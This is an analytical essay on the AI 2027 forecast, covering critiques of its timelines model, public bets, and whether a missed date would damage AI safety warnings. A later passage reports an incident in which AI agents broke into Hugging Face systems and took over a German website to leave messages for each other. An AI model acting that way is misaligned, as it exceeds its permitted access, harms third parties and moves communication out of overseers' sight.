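The authors were grading themselves, and some of the quantities, including the research speed-up, were their own estimates. Outside assessments have been at least as favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the predictions for mid-2025 running about a month late, but acknowledged that these were the easiest to verify. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch adapted the authors' models in 2025 and expected slower progress. A year later, the company wrote that many predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality and that it was updating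 its forecasts. *AI 2027 Tracker* has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions, and its author reported in April 2026 that the risks were arriving before the capabilities. The tracker is not neutral, however, because its author also hopes it will create a sense of urgency.

No one can fully grade the 2026 predictions until the year is over. The July revision suggests that real progress was catching up with the scenario, and by November the authors thought AI was speeding up AI progress more than the scenario had forecast. But that is only one measure, and it is again their own estimate.

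### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The technical work behind the date has a weaker record than the story. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, focusing on the simpler of its two versions. This version extends the trend in METR's time horizon until AI can handle tasks long enough for it to count as a superhuman coder.

titotal's main target was the shape of the trend. An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. The authors gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even before the model counts any help from AI in doing the research.

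This calculation does not include the starting time horizon, so an AI that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. Titotal concluded that the curve made little sense and that the authors had given almost no evidence for choosing it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes its author's earlier suspicion of the curve, which led him to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

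In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a much weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. They admitted that they had published with underdeveloped reasoning, but they kept the superexponential trend and now thought it deserved a probability above 45%.

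They gave two reasons. First, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend can never reach. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once. The first argument is sound, but it shows only that the trend must steepen before AI becomes that capable. To judge when the steepening starts, Lifland relied largely on his own sense of how much harder longer coding projects are, which he did not consider strong evidence.

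titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It did so poorly, and it implied that AI tools had once made research slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug. The model's research speed-up was supposed to rise from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers as the halfway point, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation to the part above 1, which gives about 1.9. Correcting this moved the median for the superhuman coder nine months later. The superexponential trend then fitted the past much better, but the authors acknowledged that this was partly luck, since they had not run the test before publishing.

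Even a good fit would not have settled the question. titotal drew several curves that all roughly matched the past data. Superhuman coders arrive in less than a year on one curve and never arrive on another. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

The AI 2027 website also showed a graph with a curve that the forecasting model had not produced. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared the graph when new AI models seemed to match it. The curve was a simplified version that Lifland had meant to replace with a real run of the forecasting model, but he ran out of time. The authors later found a bug in the simplified version too. They apologised for the errors and added real runs to the graph, but they thought titotal had exaggerated the problem. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run in which superhuman coders arrive on the story's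 schedule, so a correct graph would have made the new AI models look like stronger evidence for short timelines. The authors' later grading supports this, as time horizons in 2025 grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of the typical run.

The benchmarks and gaps version of the model had a different weakness. The authors had fitted a curve to scores on the research engineering tests, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo said their write-up had not hidden this, but they revised it to make the point clearer. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

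In his first reply, in June 2025, Lifland wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the authors' overall median, though he later added that they might. After the authors dealt with the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the simpler version's median date for the superhuman coder under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

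They reject titotal's conclusion that the model was bad and that people should not base decisions on it. They think such errors are normal in a young field, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. A 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously. But a model whose median can move by more than two years when two readers check it gives little support for any particular year. Its successor was also wrong in November 2026, this time by being too slow.

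### The two bets

Kokotajlo and colleagues announced two public bets soon after publication, and neither has been settled. The bet with Diego Basch over the superhuman coder is at even odds and runs until the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge.

Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will turn out less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". If AI 2027 is judged at least as accurate in April 2028, Kulveit pays the authors $800. Otherwise, they pay Kulveit $100. The judges will come from a group of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs at the time. The authors should expect to profit if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of at least matching the earlier essay's accuracy. Kokotajlo accepted the terms, but the colleague who wrote the announcement complained that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan."

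## Does a warning that may miss its date help or harm AI safety?

If AI 2027 turns out to be wrong, its authors will lose a little money on their bets. Their critics worry that the error would do greater harm by discrediting everyone who warns about AI.

Lunt feared that in 2028, once people noticed that nothing like the predicted disaster had occurred, AI alignment might be "taken as seriously as the 2012 apocalypse theory was in 2013". (Some people had believed that an ancient Mayan calendar foretold the end of the world in December 2012.) Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern". He admitted in response that the team should probably have stressed its uncertainty more or moved the story to a later year.

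Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, objected to the title "AI 2027". He thought it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", for short-term gains "at the expense of more cooperative actors". On this view, the authors got the attention in 2025, but people who had carefully avoided naming a year would share the embarrassment later. Yudkowsky had long told people to stop exchanging timeline predictions. He didn't complain about the title at the time because he expected that complaining would have no effect.

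Yudkowsky's objection to the title surprised Kokotajlo. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before launch. Yudkowsky said his silence may have been a mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who thought he had some influence on the project, defended naming a date. He said people who believe in such short timelines should say so "loudly and publicly", so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can stand corrected if nothing happens. Lifland agreed. This is a good reason not to hide a sincere forecast, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about who is harmed by a mistake, since a correction in 2028 would embarrass more people than the five who signed the scenario.

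Keeping quiet about dates might not protect those people either, because it is hard to call a danger urgent without suggesting roughly when it will arrive. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Yudkowsky had himself implied short timelines in a bet about 2030 and a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the authors' timelines were too aggressive but told them not to worry much about the title. He reasoned that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a "normal technology", nobody will fault them for the date. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. His argument leaves out a middle case, in which AI has become very important but humans still direct the research and experts still disagree about what comes next. Critics could then easily attack "AI 2027" for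 its date, while a scenario called "AI 2029" would still have two years to go.

An online essayist thought worried people should calm down if 2028 feels much like today, and asked whether the authors had really believed their date or had picked one close enough to frighten people. The essayist said that choosing a date to frighten people would exhaust the audience and amount to crying wolf. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then he had moved his median estimate about a year later, to the end of 2028.

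Another reader suggested that the message was more like a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027, perhaps a hundred times what most people assume. The essayist doubted that most people can use such a number. They hear 10% as either "It's not going to happen" or "It's guaranteed to happen", so publicity for the scenario moves them from dismissing it to treating it as certain. The essayist predicted that by 2028 they will have forgotten AI 2027 or will cite it as a reason to dismiss other warnings. Kokotajlo's sincerity answers the question about his motives, but it doesn't change how people interpret a 10% chance.

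### The doctor and the rising dose

Four months before AI 2027 came out, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released an audio version of Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a general defence of early warnings. He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

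The doctor warned only that the next dose might be the dangerous one, so no prediction failed. Alexander applied the same reasoning to a proposed California law that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Opponents said safety advocates had already worried about smaller models that proved harmless. Alexander thought it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, so a test might be worth running a tenth time even if the first nine found nothing.

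He also limited the argument. His character Penny Panic warns before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. A drug must become toxic at some dose, but a dictatorship doesn't become inevitable after enough elections, so Penny's failed warnings count against her. Listeners should lose trust slowly in someone who gives a 2% chance each time and quickly in someone who gives 98%.

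Alexander compared two theories that start out equally likely. One puts the chance of disaster at 2% per step, and the other puts it at zero. Three safe steps have a probability of 0.98³, or about 94%, under the first theory, so they lower its probability only from 50% to 48.5%. If it had put the chance at 90% per step, three safe steps would have lowered its probability to about 0.1%.

One of Alexander's readers found a weak point by asking how many safe doses the doctor should watch before deciding that the drug is harmless. Another reader's example shows how to work this out. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After 990 quiet days, only a hundredth of that 99% is left, which is about the same as the 1% originally given to "never", so the event is now about as likely to happen in the last 10 days as not to happen at all.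 The calculation requires a forecaster to say in advance how the probability is spread over time, so one advantage of publishing a timeline is that it makes the calculation possible.

A third reader doubted that danger from AI rises like a dose, because people may learn to defend themselves by practising on weaker systems.

Even if the analogy holds, it defends only the claim that AI may become dangerous now. A 2027 without dangerous AI would still refute the claim that AI will become dangerous by then. AI 2027 can be read as making either claim, because its notes express uncertainty while its story states what happens month by month.

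### What a miss should cost

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives it 2%, so they give it a 65% and a 98% chance of not arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, then by Bayes' rule the listener should multiply the odds in favour of the forecaster by 0.65 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.66, which leaves the forecaster with a 40% chance of being right. If the listener had heard the forecaster say 95%, the factor would be 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.05, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

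| Chance the listener heard | Factor after a miss | Belief in the forecaster, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 35% | 0.66 | 40% |
| 65% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

The harm therefore depends mostly on what people heard. If the essayist is right about how people round risks, hardly anyone is in the middle rows. People who rounded the risk down to nothing never took in the warning, and people who rounded it up will feel deceived if the prediction misses its date.

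A correct forecast would raise credibility much more than a modest miss would lower it. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the forecaster who said 35% gains credibility relative to one who said 2% by a factor of 0.35 ÷ 0.02, or 17.5. But the authors think there may be little time left by then to use the extra credibility.

Their own position in the table has moved. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, but that conversation was recorded before their dates moved earlier again. With the November range of 35–65%, a miss would count considerably more against them. All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, so a miss on that milestone would cut their odds roughly in half or worse. In 2025 they could say that their medians were later than the year in the title, but they no longer can for this milestone.

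The calculation covers only trust in a forecast about speed. An AGI that arrives in 2032 could be just as misaligned as one that arrives in 2027, so a missed date would barely change a careful listener's mind about the danger. The critics fear that most listeners won't make this distinction and will trust other people's warnings less too.

### What people heard

Some readers heard more confidence than the authors had. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes AI 2027 as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Yet Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone close to 50%, and that he is now below 50%. El Louadi is only one academic reader, and "obsolete" is closer to the authors' view than "destroy", but the essayist would have predicted the "almost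 certainly".

Lifland suspected that many people had taken the forecast too seriously and many others not seriously enough. He was therefore reluctant to add disclaimers, which he thought might lead people outside his own circle to dismiss the work as useless. He also thought that people who come to AI safety through AI 2027 probably have a clearer picture of the threat than people who arrive by other routes, because the story is detailed.

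People accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf before AI 2027 came out. At an earlier conference, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer sympathetic to AI safety then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI disaster that had already failed. None of the replies met the writer's admittedly high bar, though some pointed to proposals for strict rules on models that now look harmless. So avoiding dates had not protected AI safety from the accusation, but AI 2027 gave critics a famous prediction with a year attached, which they had lacked before.

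### Harm from a warning that people believe

A near date can also do harm if people believe it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich. He thinks they also helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He connects this to a dispute in which the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic to allow military uses the company had refused. He adds that the public may stop listening just before real AGI arrives.

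Both harms could happen. Investors and governments could first believe the warning and speed up the race, and the public could later stop believing it and block regulation.

Marcus's case rests partly on his view that the warnings oversold current AI, and that view has become harder to defend since METR's findings at Anthropic. But the argument about publicity doesn't depend on it. An investor who believes AGI is close and isn't afraid of it has a reason to invest immediately, and that investment is more dangerous if AI 2027 is right about the date. It is hard to say how much AI 2027 contributed to such investment, because the heads of the AI companies were already making similar predictions to the same investors.

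### Political effects so far

Nobody can yet observe how the public reacts to a missed date, because 2027 hasn't begun. The closest case so far came in January 2026, when newspapers reported the authors' later dates as a retreat. If later dates discredit AI safety, politicians should have become less interested in it after that.

Lawmakers' interest seems to have grown. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable in the House of Representatives that April, where existential fears came up alongside more ordinary worries such as AI-generated pornography. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that safety concerns were growing by the day but that Congress was doing little about them.

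Recent incidents explain much of this concern. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and taken over a German website to leave messages for each other. Events like these can raise concern about AI whatever people think of a forecast, so they could easily hide any damage the January headlines did.

Kokotajlo testified at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing on 30 September, where the Hugging Face attack was a major subject. Kokotajlo (2026) records in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he told senators it was unclear when companies would succeed in automating AI research, but that it "could happen any year now". He then gave his own guess of "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

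He tied the forecast to the attack, in which about a thousand agents had taken part, and said a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People who now manage AI systems like employees would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI. Senators could take this seriously without accepting any particular year, which was fortunate because the team moved its forecast to 2027 less than six weeks later.

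The hearing shows that Kokotajlo could still get a respectful audience after his dates had moved several times. It doesn't show that AI 2027 won him the invitation, since he is also a former OpenAI employee who left in protest. The senators also disagreed on what to do. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called for new regulation against the wishes of much of his party and the White House. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported a split over whether slowing down would give China the lead, which politicians can dispute even if they fully believe the warning.

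Other dated warnings have found an audience. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) reported that lawmakers responded by demanding action from Congress. The warning spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many earlier ones had not. People evidently still paid attention to dated warnings, but they had not yet seen a famous one miss its date.

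### The November warning

In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They said companies were not on track to align such a system, and they thought China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

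The press treated the earlier date as news. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran an article titled *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his story". It quotes Kokotajlo as writing that he felt fear, sadness and anger, but presents the change as a sign that even the most aggressive forecasters may have underestimated AI. It also points out that METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. Moving the date earlier made the authors look too cautious, after the January headlines had made them look alarmist.

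Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw potential for an AI takeover within six to twelve months and had called for a pause. If 2027 passes quietly, critics will be able to cite warnings like his as well as AI 2027. Mowshowitz worried that some people were already treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought a plan that needs more time than that is bad, but so is one that fails if the crucial events come later.

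If 2027 passes without the predicted events, that might also mean the warning worked. AI 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown is what its authors are asking for. The millennium bug is a discouraging precedent. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed without disaster, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. The AI 2027 authors at least stated their no-slowdown assumption in advance, so they could fairly point to it after a visible pause, but not if companies kept racing and the technology was simply slower than expected.

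### What the authors changed

The authors now plan to update their timelines regularly, and they present changes as normal. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This should reduce the damage from a miss, because anyone who follows the updates will see a forecast change before its date arrives. But people who see only the headlines will notice that Kokotajlo's dates moved from 2028 to 2030 and then back towards 2027 in about a year and a half.

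The AI Futures Project's next scenario, AI 2040, also uses its date differently. It came out in July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". The year is part of a recommendation, so its passing can't refute the scenario. Before publication, Lifland had told AXRP that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 by default.

Forecasters still write headlines that leave out their ranges and conditions. Lifland and colleagues gave both in their November post, but its title ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".
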